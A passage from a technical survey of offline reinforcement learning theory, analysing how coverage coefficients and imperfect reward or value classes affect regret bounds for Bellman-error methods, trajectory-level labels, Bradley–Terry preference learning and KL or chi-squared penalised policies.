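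When the data leave out some states, or when the learner observes only each state's features, lower bounds match this expression up to constants in certain parameter ranges, so no other algorithm can do much better than LSTD there. But if every state has a positive probability in the data and the learner can tell the states apart, the best possible factor is 1. In the example, a learner could estimate the reward and the next state for A and B separately, compute the true values 1.8 and 1.6, and fit the feature to those. This requires enough data on every state, which is unrealistic when the states are conversations.

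### An error that is small everywhere

In one-step problems, a different estimator removes the coverage factor from the approximation term if some function in the class is close to the truth everywhere. Two results extend this to sequential problems.

The first comes from Xie and Jiang, who give the learner a class W of candidate density ratios in addition to the value class. Their second algorithm looks for the q whose largest weighted average Bellman error, |E_μ[w · (Tq − q)]| over all w in W, is as small as possible. This needs no squared loss and no helper class. Its regret bound is

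2/(1 − γ_d) · (ε_avg + ε_W + estimation error),

where ε_avg is the value of that minimum on unlimited data, and ε_W measures how badly W approximates the density ratios of the greedy policies.

No coverage coefficient multiplies the two approximation terms, but ε_avg already includes the weights. If W contains exactly the true ratios, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that ε_avg can be as large as √C_eff · ε_Q. The factor √C_eff is avoided when some q has a Bellman error of at most ε∞ at every state and action, because each true ratio averages to 1 over the recorded data and ε_avg is then at most ε∞. This approach requires W to represent the density ratio of every policy the learner might output.

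Amortila and colleagues avoid modelling density ratios by putting the filter of disagreement-based regression into the minimax algorithm. They assume that some function in G has a Bellman error of at most ε∞ everywhere and that G contains a function within ε∞ of every Bellman update. They measure coverage by C_conc, the largest ratio d^π/μ over all greedy policies, states and actions. Their regret bound is of order

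ε∞/(1 − γ_d) + √(C_conc · log|G|/n)/(1 − γ_d).

Under the same assumptions, the approximation term of the standard minimax algorithm is of order ε∞√C_conc/(1 − γ_d). If γ_d = 0.99, ε∞ = 0.01 and C_conc = 10,000, then, ignoring constants, the term is 1 for the filtered algorithm and 100 for the standard one, which equals the largest possible value.

The improvement requires coverage to be measured by density ratios. The Bellman transfer coefficient, C_transfer, is the sequential form of the smaller, class-restricted coefficient described earlier. For each q in G, the relevant difference is between q and the function in G closest to Tq. C_transfer is the largest factor by which the mean square of this difference can grow from the recorded data to the states a policy visits. The earlier lower bound applies to this coefficient too, so the method of Amortila and colleagues cannot avoid an error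 of order ε∞√C_transfer in the worst case.

C_transfer can be finite when C_conc is infinite, so the smaller coefficient does not always give the worse guarantee, though it may seem to at first. This happens in the earlier one-step problem with a response that was never recorded, because the filtered regression has no ratings for that response to correct a wrong extrapolation.

The improvement also disappears if the Bellman errors are small only on average over the offline data. Amplification by √C_conc is then unavoidable, as in one-step problems. Because the learned policy is greedy, the estimation term still requires coverage of every policy the class can produce.

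### Covering only the comparator

The three-step argument for pessimism has a sequential version. For each policy π, the learner keeps every q in G whose Bellman error under T^π is small on the offline data, and scores π by the lowest starting value any of them predicts. It then picks the policy with the highest score. Bellman-consistent pessimism (Xie and colleagues, 2021) and adversarially trained actor-critic (Cheng and colleagues, 2022) are methods of this kind. They evaluate policies one at a time, so G has to approximate the value function Q^π of each policy the learner considers.

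The argument depends on coverage in two places. First, the comparator's score is too low by at most the sum of its Bellman errors over time. Every function the learner kept has a small error on the offline data, so the comparator's coverage is enough to bound this sum. Second, the learned policy's score must not be too high, which holds if the learner kept some function close to Q^π̂ on the states that π̂ visits. If the class approximates Q^π̂ well only on the offline data, the bound again includes the factor √C(π̂).

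Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a bound that shows both parts. In a problem with H steps, its approximation terms are, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

√(H · C_sa(π*)) · ε_V + √(H · C_sa(π*)) · ε_U + H · ε_V.

C_sa(π*) is the largest ratio, at any step, between π*'s probability of a state-action pair and the data policy's. The error ε_U is the largest root-mean-square distance, measured on the record, from a Bellman update to the class. The error ε_V measures how well the class can satisfy each policy's Bellman equation under the worst distribution over states and actions. So the bound has only a single-policy coefficient, but a small ε_V requires accuracy well beyond the record. With H = 20, C_sa(π*) = 2 and both errors at 0.05, the three terms sum to about 1.6, compared with a largest possible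 value of 20.

Methods that fit Q* directly need the class to represent only that one value function. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) proves that learning can take arbitrarily many samples even when the class contains Q* and is complete, so that ε_Q and ε_T are both zero, and the data covers the optimal policy with a coefficient of at most 2.

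In the construction, the learner first chooses between two actions whose chances of a reward are 1/2 and 1/2 + κ. The better action leads to a large group of states that all lead to a state s_B, where a recorded action earns a reward of 1. The worse action leads to another large group of states that all lead to s_A, where one of two other actions earns 1, but neither appears in the record. An optimal learner could earn 1 in the last step from either state, but a learner that knows only the record can be sure of doing so only from s_B.

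To find the route to s_B, the learner can compare the rewards of the first two actions, which takes on the order of 1/κ² samples. It can also try to trace the route through the intermediate states. Because the records are separate single steps, this works only if some intermediate state appears both as the result of a first action and as the start of a later step, which takes about √|S| samples when there are |S| states. The value class does not help, because all four of its functions assign a value of 1 to every intermediate state. The lower bound for an expected regret of ε is therefore of order min(√|S|, 1/κ²)/ε. Since κ can be arbitrarily small and |S| arbitrarily large, no bound can depend only on the comparator's coverage, the size of the class and the horizon. Recording whole trajectories does not solve this in general, since a version of the lower bound grows exponentially with H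 until it reaches one of the other two limits.

This result shows that a learner can narrow down the candidates for Q* arbitrarily far and still be unable to identify a safe policy. An additional assumption can solve this problem, and the simplest is that the values of the best and second-best actions differ by at least κ in every state. Chen and Jiang's 2022 paper combines this assumption with a class of density ratios that need only include the optimal policy's ratio. Their algorithm discards functions whose gap is smaller than κ or whose weighted average Bellman error is large, then picks the remaining function q with the lowest predicted starting value.

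Summing the Bellman errors over the states that π* visits shows why this works. If their averages are zero, the predicted starting value equals

J(π*) + Σ_h E_{π*}[q(s_h,π_q(s_h)) − q(s_h,π*(s_h))].

No term of the sum is negative, since π_q picks the action with the highest q. But Q* is among the candidates, so the lowest predicted value is at most J(π*), and every term must be zero. In each state that π* visits, π*'s action therefore has the same q value as π_q's action. If there is a gap between the best action and the rest, the two actions must be the same.

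By the same calculation, if errors of any kind allow the sum to reach e, the greedy policy departs from π* with probability at most e/κ, and its regret is at most He/κ. This bound no longer depends on the learned policy's coverage, but it grows as the gap κ shrinks. For H = 20 and e = 0.01, the bound is 2 when κ = 0.1 and 20 when κ = 0.01, which is the whole range of possible values.

Liu and colleagues show that two other conditions can replace the gap, one of which is a penalty for departing from a reference policy. They split regret into the difficulty of choosing a safe policy and the error in estimating values. They give three conditions for each part, and any condition for policy choice works with any condition for value estimation, such as completeness or a class of density ratios. Their general bound assumes that the value function class contains Q*.

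### One label for a whole trajectory

Raters often judge a finished conversation or a completed task, so the data has one label per trajectory instead of a reward per step. The obvious measure of coverage is the ratio of a trajectory's probability under the target policy to its probability under the data policy, which grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the data policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at each of 20 steps, a policy with a fixed sequence of actions has a trajectory ratio of 2²⁰, about a million, even though its state-action ratio at each step is only 2.

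The smaller ratio can be enough if the total reward is a sum of rewards for the individual steps. In this example, suppose there is just one state per step. The error of a fitted reward at step h is then m_h + δ_h for one action and m_h − δ_h for the other. Let M be the sum of all the m_h. On the recorded trajectories, the signs of the δ_h are independent, so the mean squared error of the total is

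ε² = M² + δ₁² + … + δ_H².

For any fixed sequence of actions, the error of the total is at most |M| + |δ₁| + … + |δ_H|, which is at most √(H + 1) · ε by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. With 20 steps, the multiplier √(H + 1) is 4.6, while the square root of the trajectory ratio is 1,024. The multiplier is smaller because the total can be nearly right on most random trajectories only if the differences between the actions are nearly right at every step.

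The calculation only requires the true reward and its approximation to be sums over steps, so the true per-step reward can lie outside the reward class. Suppose instead that raters add a bonus of 1 for one exact sequence of 20 actions. The best sum of per-step rewards ignores this bonus almost entirely. Its root-mean-square error on the record is about 0.001, but its error on that sequence is almost 1, so the multiplier is the full 1,024. Approximation error in the per-step rewards is therefore far less dangerous than error from assuming that those rewards add up.

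Jia, Rakhlin and Xie studied how to recover per-step rewards from trajectory labels in 2025, and Ren and Xie give a guarantee for general transitions. Ren and Xie's learner fits per-step rewards to the recorded totals while it evaluates policies pessimistically. Its estimation error is of order H²√(C_sa(π*)/n), up to logarithmic factors, and involves no trajectory ratio. They also prove a lower bound of order H²/√n for problems where C_sa(π*) is at most 2, so a learner needs on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories to reach a regret of ε. The corresponding lower bound when every reward is recorded is H³/ε². Observing only totals therefore adds a factor of H to the lower bound on the number of trajectories, even if the transitions are deterministic and known.

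This theorem allows approximation error in the value class, through the terms ε_V and ε_U above, but requires the reward class to contain the true per-step reward exactly. The √(H + 1) calculation suggests that this requirement may be stronger than necessary, although the calculation relies on independent choices in a chain with one state per step.

If the outcome is not a sum of per-step rewards, good state-action coverage may not be enough to learn a good policy, even with an exactly correct reward class. Ren and Xie study tasks that succeed only if every step does, so the outcome is the product of H rewards that are each 0 or 1. They construct problems with C_sa(π*) ≤ 2 in which any learner has a worst-case expected regret of at least ¼(1 − n · 2^(1−H)). With 20 steps and 100,000 labelled trajectories, this lower bound is 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning is hard because almost every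 recorded trajectory fails, and a failure gives very little information about which steps were wrong.

When a trajectory's reward is the sum of its per-step rewards, Ren and Xie extend their guarantee to data that contain only preferences between pairs of trajectories. The value-class terms stay the same, and the true reward must still be in the reward class.

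## What changes when the labels are pairwise preferences

The bounds for imperfect reward classes have so far relied on numerical ratings. With preference labels, the learner has to infer the size of a reward difference from how often raters choose one response over the other. Once a response is clearly better, raters choose it almost every time, whether it is better by four units or by six. Large differences are therefore hard to measure, and a reward class that cannot fit every difference may fit the large ones badly.

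### Maximum likelihood fits probabilities

For a recorded pair of responses a and a′ to a prompt x, let d* = r*(x,a) − r*(x,a′) be the true reward difference, and let d_f be the difference between the scores of a candidate f. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters choose a with probability σ(d*), while f predicts σ(d_f). With unlimited data, maximum likelihood selects the f in F with the smallest average, over the recorded pairs, of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

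KL = σ(d*) · log[σ(d*)/σ(d_f)] + (1 − σ(d*)) · log[(1 − σ(d*))/(1 − σ(d_f))].

The divergence is zero only if the two probabilities are equal. If F contains r*, the minimum is zero, and the selected function has the right reward difference on every recorded pair. Otherwise the function with the closest probabilities may not have the closest rewards.

In an invented example, a prompt has an excellent, a good and a broken response. Half of the recorded pairs compare the excellent response with the broken one, and half compare the good response with the broken one. The class contains two candidates.

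| | Truth | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of the excellent response | 6 | 3.9 | 5 |
| Reward of the good response | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Reward of the broken response | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Excellent chosen over broken | 99.8% | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Good chosen over broken | 98.2% | 98.2% | 95.3% |
| Mean squared error of the differences | 0 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Mean KL divergence | 0 | 0.0062 | 0.0071 |

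The second candidate has more accurate reward differences and ranks the responses correctly. But the first has slightly more accurate probabilities, so maximum likelihood selects it. The greedy policy then gives the good response instead of the excellent one, with a regret of 2. As in earlier examples, more data makes the mistake more likely, and with 100,000 comparisons the learner picks the first candidate more than 99% of the time.

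Fitting probabilities can also help. Suppose two prompts are equally common, each with two responses, and the true reward differences are 4 and 0.5. One candidate has differences of 4 and −0.5, and the other has 6 and 0.5. Least squares on the differences selects the first, which gets the order wrong at the second prompt and has a regret of 0.25. The second candidate orders both pairs correctly, and maximum likelihood selects it because an error of 2 on a pair that raters agree about barely changes the predicted probability.

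### From probabilities back to rewards

How much a probability error matters depends on the slope of σ, which is

σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) = 1/(2 + e^z + e^(−z)).

The slope is 1/4 at zero and falls off on both sides. Suppose no true or fitted difference is larger than B in absolute value. The slope between d* and d_f is then at least 1/S, where S = 2 + e^B + e^(−B), and the mean value theorem gives

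|d* − d_f| ≤ S · |σ(d*) − σ(d_f)|.

For B = 4, S is about 57, so a probability error of one percentage point can hide a reward error of 0.57.

This conversion wastes some information, because maximum likelihood minimises the divergence and not the squared probability error. As a function of d_f, the divergence is zero at d* with zero slope, and its second derivative is σ′(d_f). Taylor's theorem therefore gives

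(d* − d_f)²/(2S) ≤ KL ≤ (d* − d_f)²/8.

These two inequalities are enough to connect the fit to ε₂. Suppose the two responses in each pair are independent draws from π_ref.

1. The function in F closest to r* has a mean squared difference error of at most 2ε₂², so its average divergence is at most ε₂²/4.
2. The maximum-likelihood fit f̂ has an average divergence no larger than that, so its mean squared difference error is at most S·ε₂²/2.
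3. The centred mean squared error γ² is half of the mean squared difference error, which gives γ ≤ ½√S · ε₂.

The earlier proof for pessimistic policies needs nothing from the fitted reward except γ. With unlimited data and this value as its radius, the pessimistic learner therefore satisfies

regret ≤ √S · ε₂ · √(C(π) − 1)

for every comparator π that gives one response per prompt. The corresponding bound for least squares on ratings has 2 in place of √S. This derivation covers recorded comparisons with an imperfect reward class, which neither the theorem of Zhan and colleagues nor that of Lee and colleagues does, although it leaves out estimation error.

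| Largest difference B | How often raters choose the better response | S | ½√S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 88% | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 98% | 57 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 405 | 10 |

A developer cannot make S small by rescaling the rewards, because the Bradley–Terry model fixes their scale. If raters choose the best response over the worst 98% of the time, the rewards of those two responses differ by about 4. If ε₂ is 0.2, which is 5% of that range, and C(π) = 2, the bound is 1.5 for preferences and 0.4 for ratings. If C(π) is 10 instead, the bound for preferences is 4.5, which is larger than the range itself.

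The factor ½√S reflects how maximum likelihood weights errors and is not just an artefact of the proof. When errors are small, an error of e on pairs where raters split evenly lowers the expected log-likelihood by the same amount as an error of about ½√S · e on equally common pairs where the true difference is close to B. At B = 4, the error on the lopsided pairs can be nearly four times as large for the same drop in likelihood.

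### If the Bradley–Terry model is false

The calculation so far allows for a reward class that is too small. A larger class can solve that problem, but it cannot help if no reward function makes the Bradley–Terry model fit the raters' preferences.

Careless raters depart mildly from the Bradley–Terry model. If raters choose at random a fifth of the time and otherwise follow the model, they choose a response 4 units better 88.6% of the time. A Bradley–Terry fit to that pair alone estimates the difference as 2.05. For a response 1 unit better, the estimate is 0.78. The fit preserves the order of each pair but compresses large differences more than small ones, so no single reward function reproduces all the probabilities. Zhan and colleagues allow any increasing function in place of σ, provided the learner knows which one the raters follow.

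Disagreement among raters can do more damage. Suppose 70% of raters prefer response a by 1 unit and 30% prefer a′ by 4 units, and each rater follows the Bradley–Terry model with their own rewards. Averaged over raters, the reward of a′ is 0.5 higher. But a wins 51.7% of the comparisons, so its fitted reward is 0.07 higher than that of a′. The learner therefore picks a, with a regret of 0.5 under the average reward. The regret would be the same with perfect coverage, unlimited data and a reward class containing every function.

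"True reward" can mean several things here. An analyst can define r* independently of the labels, for example as the average of the raters' rewards. Regret then keeps its meaning, but the labels are a distorted measurement of r*. If p is the actual probability that raters choose a, the triangle inequality adds a term for this distortion:

RMS(d* − d_f) ≤ S · [RMS(p − σ(d_f)) + RMS(p − σ(d*))],

where RMS is the root mean square over the recorded pairs. The first term measures how well f predicts the labels, and the second does not depend on F at all. Both then go through the coverage multiplier.

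Another option is to define r* as the reward function that best fits the labels, but if preferences form a cycle, r* then depends on which pairs the dataset contains. Suppose raters choose a over b, b over c and c over a, each two thirds of the time. If the dataset contains only the first two comparisons, the best fit ranks a first and predicts that a beats c 80% of the time, although raters choose a over c only a third of the time. If the dataset omits a different pair, a different response ranks first. If all three pairs are equally common, the three rewards are equal.

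An analyst can also judge a policy without using rewards, by how often raters choose its responses over those of a fixed opponent. This goal still makes sense when preferences are cyclic, but the win rate depends on the opponent, and the regret bounds above would not apply to it.

### Coverage of pairs

Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so a learner cannot estimate the absolute value of a policy π. It can estimate how much better π is than a baseline policy π₀ by averaging the fitted reward difference between a response from π and one from π₀. The dataset therefore needs to cover such pairs of responses.

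Covering each response separately may not be enough. Suppose a prompt has two short and two long responses, and raters only compare short with short and long with long. Each response makes up a quarter of the record, so C = 4 for any of them. But adding ten to the scores of both long responses leaves every predicted label unchanged, so the record contains no information about whether long responses are better than short ones. The earlier proof avoided this problem by assuming that the two responses in each pair were independent draws from π_ref.

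For other records, the natural coefficient is the average over recorded pairs of the squared ratio

(probability of the pair under π and π₀) / (probability of the pair in the record).

The average difference error for π and π₀ is at most the root-mean-square difference error on the record times the square root of this coefficient, by the same change of measure as before. In the example with the short and long responses, the coefficient is infinite if π gives a long response and π₀ a short one.

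The choice of baseline can make the coefficient much smaller. If the two responses in each pair are independent, and π₀ is the distribution of the second, the second response cancels, leaving the ordinary ratio between π and the distribution of the first response. Zhan and colleagues recommend this baseline for another reason. Their coefficient K compares each candidate reward with r* on the comparator and on the recorded data. When the comparator is the baseline itself, K is zero, and their theorem guarantees that the learned policy is at least as good as the policy that produced the second responses.

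That guarantee depends on realizability. In the earlier example, the data contain equal numbers of one- and two-paragraph summaries, scores are linear, and only two-paragraph summaries earn true reward. The data policy has a value of 0.5, but Zhan and colleagues' learner gets 0, even though K is zero when the data policy is both comparator and baseline. A developer who relied on the guarantee to avoid doing worse than the data policy would lose half of the reward range.

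Zhan and colleagues also study raters who compare single actions in a sequential problem. Their learner is greedy, and they assume that the optimal policy rarely visits states where another action is nearly as good as the best one. In the coefficient, one action of each pair comes from the optimal policy and the other from the uniform distribution. The coefficient is small if the data cover the states the optimal policy visits, the first recorded action covers the optimal one, and the second covers all actions. The developer controls the last condition, because it depends only on which alternatives raters see.

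### Where the existing theorems need the true reward

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved an early guarantee for offline preference learning with linear rewards. As Zhan and colleagues restate it, the number of comparisons needed for a regret of ε is of order

C_lin² · e^(4LW) · d · log(1/δ) / ε²,

where d is the number of features, L bounds the length of the feature vectors, W bounds the length of the weight vector, and δ is the failure probability. C_lin is large if the recorded feature differences vary little in the direction from the baseline's average features to the comparator's. The exponential is roughly S², since reward differences can be as large as 2LW. The learner is pessimistic: it considers all weight vectors in an ellipsoid around the maximum-likelihood weights and scores each policy by the least favourable of them.

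The theorem requires the ellipsoid to contain the true weights, so the true reward must be linear in φ. If r* = θᵀφ + ρ with some residual ρ, the fitted weights absorb whatever part of ρ is correlated with the recorded feature differences. This also happens with least squares, except that for small residuals maximum likelihood weights each pair by the slope of σ. An agnostic version of the theorem would need an extra term for the resulting shift in the weights and another for the residual at a policy's responses. The ellipsoid would also have to stay wide enough to cover the shift as the data grow.

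The theorem of Zhan and colleagues allows general reward classes. With high probability, regret against the comparator π is at most of order

K(π) · S · √(log(N/δ)/n),

where N is a measure of the size of the reward class. For linear rewards, this recovers the result of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao up to logarithmic factors. The learner keeps every reward in F whose total log-likelihood is within a fixed allowance, of order log(N/δ), of the best, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case advantage over the baseline.

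The proof uses realizability twice. First, it ensures that every reward the learner keeps is close to r* on the data, because the best fit converges to r*. Second, it ensures that the learner keeps r*, which keeps the learned policy's score from being too high. In one-step problems, F can instead contain a function that differs from r* by an amount that depends only on the prompt. That function generates the same labels and regrets, so the theorem applies with it in place of r*.

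Suppose the error depends on the response, and some f̄ in F is within ε∞ of r* everywhere. Its reward differences are off by at most 2ε∞, so its average divergence is at most ε∞²/2, and its total log-likelihood may fall short of the best by about n·ε∞²/2. As n grows, this gap exceeds any allowance of order log(N/δ), and the learner may discard f̄ even though it is accurate everywhere. Least squares can likewise reject such a function in favor of one that fits the common responses slightly better.

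Adding n·ε∞²/2 to the allowance fixes this. With unlimited data, the learner keeps f̄, which overrates the learned policy relative to the baseline by at most 2ε∞. Every other reward it keeps has an average divergence of at most ε∞², and hence a root-mean-square difference error of at most √(2S) · ε∞. Following Zhan and colleagues' proof with f̄ in the role of r* then gives

regret ≤ 2ε∞ + K(π) · √(2S) · ε∞.

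This bound depends on the coverage of a single policy, but the learner needs the value of ε∞ to achieve it. For B = 4 and K = 1.4, the right-hand side is about 17ε∞. If only ε₂ is small, the best function in F could overestimate the learned policy's reward by an amount that depends on that policy's coverage, so the bound would again need the uniform multiplier. Subtracting a separate penalty for each policy's coverage, as in the bound with √S · ε₂, removes that need.

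An error term that does not vanish with more data is not always approximation error. In *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that the bound of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao for nonlinear rewards contains such a term even though the true parameters are in the class. The term is proportional to a limit on how sharply the reward function can curve as its parameters change. Chen and colleagues remove it for large enough samples, under conditions on the data and on the size of the parameter space. They object that earlier guarantees restrict the reward class so much that the truth may fall outside it, but their own analysis also assumes that the true parameters are in the class.

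### A treatment with neural networks

*Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2024) is an early analysis that does not assume realizability, though it addresses a narrower task, estimating the value of a given policy. According to the paper, no earlier work had studied learning from human feedback when the function class cannot represent the reward and value functions exactly. The learner fits a neural network to the preferences by maximum likelihood, then uses the fitted rewards to estimate the policy's value by repeated regression, much like fitted Q-iteration.

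As described above, the proof first bounds the squared error in the predicted choice probabilities by an approximation term plus an estimation term, then converts this into a bound on the squared reward error. Li and colleagues assume that raters choose among three options, one of which is a fixed state and action with a reward of zero. This anchors the scale, so the bound applies to the rewards themselves and not only to differences between them. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, which keeps the conversion factor moderate.

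If a network can approximate the true reward to within ε₀, the mean squared error of the fitted reward is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

ε₀² + ε₀^(−2k/α) / n,

where k is the number of underlying features that determine the reward and α measures how smoothly the reward depends on them. A larger network reduces the first term and increases the second. With the best network size, the error shrinks as n^(−α/(α+k)). For α = 2, reducing it tenfold takes about a hundred times as many comparisons with two underlying features, and about 100,000 times as many with eight.

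The approximation error ε₀² therefore vanishes only because the network grows with the data and the true reward is smooth. It would remain if the network's size were fixed. In both cases, the bound on the policy's value multiplies the root-mean-square reward error by a coverage factor. This factor compares a function's average under the target policy with its root mean square on the preference data, taking the worst case over sums of a network and a smooth function. These sums can include the difference between a fitted network and a smooth reward that no network in the class represents exactly. A coefficient restricted to differences between networks would not account for this error.

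The preference data and the transition data have separate coverage factors, and the reward error is multiplied by their sum, not their product. Li and colleagues still assume that the choice model is correct and that the Bellman updates of the value networks are smooth. Their result also does not address a learner's tendency to choose a policy whose value it overestimates, because someone else picks the policy. Using the result to choose among many policies would require a bound that holds for all of them, or a penalty.

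### Regressing differences between ratings

A developer who has numerical ratings can still train on pairs. Lee and colleagues compare ordinary regression on ratings with regression on differences, which fits f(x,a) − f(x,a′) to the difference between the ratings of a and a′. Because the labels are still numerical, regression on differences needs no choice model and avoids the factor S.

For any f, the mean squared error on the record is the squared mean error at each prompt, averaged over prompts, plus the centred mean squared error γ². Regression on ratings minimises this sum, whereas regression on differences minimises only γ², the part that affects regret. With unlimited data, regression on differences therefore never has a larger γ than regression on ratings.

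Differencing removes the approximation error if it comes entirely from a bonus that depends only on the prompt. Lee and colleagues' bound for a finite class then contains only estimation error, whereas their bound for ratings keeps the term 2ε₂². In their example with two prompts, regression on ratings reverses the order of the responses, but regression on differences finds the correct function once a sampled prompt has ratings for both responses. With at least two ratings per prompt, the chance that none of ten sampled prompts has ratings for both is below 1%.

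Errors that depend on the response generally remain. In the summary example, regression on differences gives the same straight line as regression on ratings, up to a constant.

Differencing can also increase estimation error. Suppose the reward is an unknown weight times a feature, and the feature is 1 for 99% of the recorded responses and 2 for the rest. Every rating provides information about the weight, but about 98% of pairs contain two responses with the same feature value and provide none. Lee and colleagues prove bounds for linear classes in which either method can be better, depending on the features and the size of the prompt-only error.

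They test this in a simulation with 200 contexts and eight rated actions per context. In each context, the eight possible actions form two groups of four, and all actions in a group have the same value. The data policy favours one group and picks from the other with probability δ. Each reward includes a bonus of typical size β that depends only on the prompt. Without this bonus, the rewards have a root-mean-square size of 1. The table gives the regret of regression on ratings minus the regret of regression on differences, so a positive number means that regression on differences did better.

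| δ | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8390 | −0.8154 | −0.5686 |
| 0.02 | −0.0040 | +0.0188 | +0.2485 |
| 0.20 | −0.0002 | +0.0090 | +0.1250 |
| 0.50 | −0.0001 | +0.0002 | +0.0045 |

At δ = 0.02, only about 4% of pairs contain actions from both groups. Regression on ratings is still only slightly better when there is no bonus, and regression on differences is already better at β = 0.5. At δ = 0, no recorded pair compares the two groups, so regression on differences fails badly, as in the example of short and long responses. Regression on ratings can compare the groups across contexts because the class assumes that the same weights apply everywhere.

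Lee and colleagues also let the learner use error on held-out differences to choose a mixture of the two methods. The regret was always close to that of the better method when δ was above zero. At δ = 0, the regret was worse because held-out differences contain no more comparisons between the groups than the training data do.

In their language-model test, the same 3B model wrote 1,000 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and three larger reward models rated them. Both methods fitted weighted sums of the 3,072 features on 800 prompts, then picked one of the 1,000 responses for each of the other 200. With 64 or more rated responses per prompt, regression on differences had significantly lower regret than the other method under all three reward models. With 512, its regret was 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% lower.

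This is good evidence that differencing can help when ratings are plentiful, but Lee and colleagues do not isolate the cause. An error that depends only on the prompt is a plausible explanation, since reward models may score all answers to some prompts higher than answers to other prompts. The test also provides little evidence about ordinary preference data, in which a prompt often has only two responses and the label is a choice instead of a number.

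In a smaller experiment, Lee and colleagues do use binary preferences, which they construct from numerical estimates of how likely each step in a mathematical solution is to lead to a correct answer. A language model then searches for solutions, guided by the fitted scores. With a linear score, it solved 16 of 100 problems when the score was trained on preferences and 15 when it was fitted by regression on the numbers. With a small neural network, the counts were 13 and 10. Each method had only one search run, so these differences could easily be chance. Lee and colleagues leave open whether the trade-off between the two kinds of regression carries over to Bradley–Terry fits.

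## KL penalties, direct preference optimisation and best-of-N sampling

The pessimistic learner in the earlier proofs subtracts γ√(C(π) − 1) from a policy's fitted reward. Developers of language models usually rely on other safeguards. Many subtract a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data policy,

KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x))].

Direct preference optimisation trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, while best-of-N sampling leaves the language model unchanged and returns the highest-scoring of N sampled responses. With both methods, as with KL penalties, the multiplier on reward error depends on how far the learned policy π̂ can move from the data. The table gives the largest possible ratio π̂(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) when fitted rewards lie between 0 and R.

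| Method | Largest ratio | Example with R = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β·KL(π‖π_ref) | e^(R/β) | 2.7 at β = 1, about 22,000 at β = 0.1 |
| Chi-squared penalty, β·C(π) | 1 + R/(2β) | 1.5 at β = 1, 6 at β = 0.1 |
| Best of N samples | N | 100 at N = 100 |
| Direct preference optimisation | No limit | |

All of these policies can randomise, so C(π) here is the average ratio, E_ref[w²]. It never exceeds the largest ratio, so the limits in the first three rows also apply to C(π̂).

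### What a KL penalty guarantees

At each prompt, the policy that maximises E_π[f̂(x,a)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) is

π̂(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) · e^(f̂(x,a)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = E_ref[e^(f̂(x,a)/β)].

Both e^(f̂/β) and its average Z lie between 1 and e^(R/β), so their quotient lies between e^(−R/β) and e^(R/β). Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove this for R = 1. They note that without the penalty, optimal policies are typically deterministic and the ratio between two of them can be infinite. The average ratio C(π̂) has a somewhat smaller limit. By Kantorovich's inequality, it is at most (2 + e^(R/β) + e^(−R/β))/4, which is 1.27 for R = β = 1 and about 5,500 for R = 1 and β = 0.1.

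A KL penalty therefore limits the learned policy's coverage coefficient without any assumption about the record, but the limit grows exponentially as β falls. The earlier three-part split of regret shows the cost. The fitted advantage of a comparator π over π̂ is now at most β·KL(π‖π_ref), so

regret ≤ β·KL(π‖π_ref) + γ√(C(π) − 1) + γ√(C(π̂) − 1).

Suppose the comparator always gives a response that makes up half of the record, so its KL divergence is log 2 ≈ 0.69. With β = 1, the last term is at most 0.52γ, but the first term is 0.69, or about 69% of the range if rewards run from 0 to 1. With β = 0.1, the first term falls to 0.07, but the last term can be as large as 74γ.

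Unlike the penalty in the pessimism proof, the KL penalty on π̂ cannot cancel the last term, because a policy can have a small KL divergence from π_ref and still have very poor coverage. If π_ref gives a response one time in a million, and a policy gives it 10% of the time but otherwise follows π_ref, the policy's KL divergence is only 1.06, but its C is about 10,000.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, deal with this problem by assumption. Their local coverage condition requires the density ratio to be at most some constant C_loc for every policy within a given KL divergence of π_ref. The global condition requires the ratio to be at most C_glo for all policies. If fitted rewards are at most R′ in absolute value, the KL-penalised policy has a KL divergence of at most 2R′/β from π_ref. They then bound its regret, measured with the KL penalty included, by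 a constant times C_loc times the root-mean-square reward error. The bound contains C_loc rather than √C_loc because they change measure for both responses in a pair at once, instead of for each response separately.

The local condition is weaker than the global one but can still be very demanding. With rewards between −½ and ½ and β = 0.1, it covers every policy with a KL divergence of up to 10. One such policy produces a text a tenth of the time that has probability 10⁻³⁰ under the reference policy (the earlier 100-token example). Its divergence is only 6.6, but its density ratio for that text is 10²⁹. The exact maximiser of the penalised objective has a density ratio of at most 22,000, so the local condition is only needed for a policy that is known to stay within the KL limit but does not maximise the objective exactly.

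### Why a chi-squared penalty is different

Now let the learner maximise E_π[f̂(x,a)] − βC(π), which amounts to a chi-squared penalty. The same split of regret, with C in place of C − 1 for simplicity, gives

regret ≤ βC(π*) + γ√C(π*) + [γ√C(π̂) − βC(π̂)].

The bracket contains everything that depends on the learned policy. It is a quadratic in √C(π̂), and its largest value is γ²/(4β), however badly the data cover π̂. Hence

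regret ≤ βC(π*) + γ√C(π*) + γ²/(4β).

The best choice is β = γ/(2√C(π*)). The first and last terms are then each γ√C(π*)/2, and the whole bound is 2γ√C(π*). The multiplier is again the single-policy one, and π* can be any comparator.

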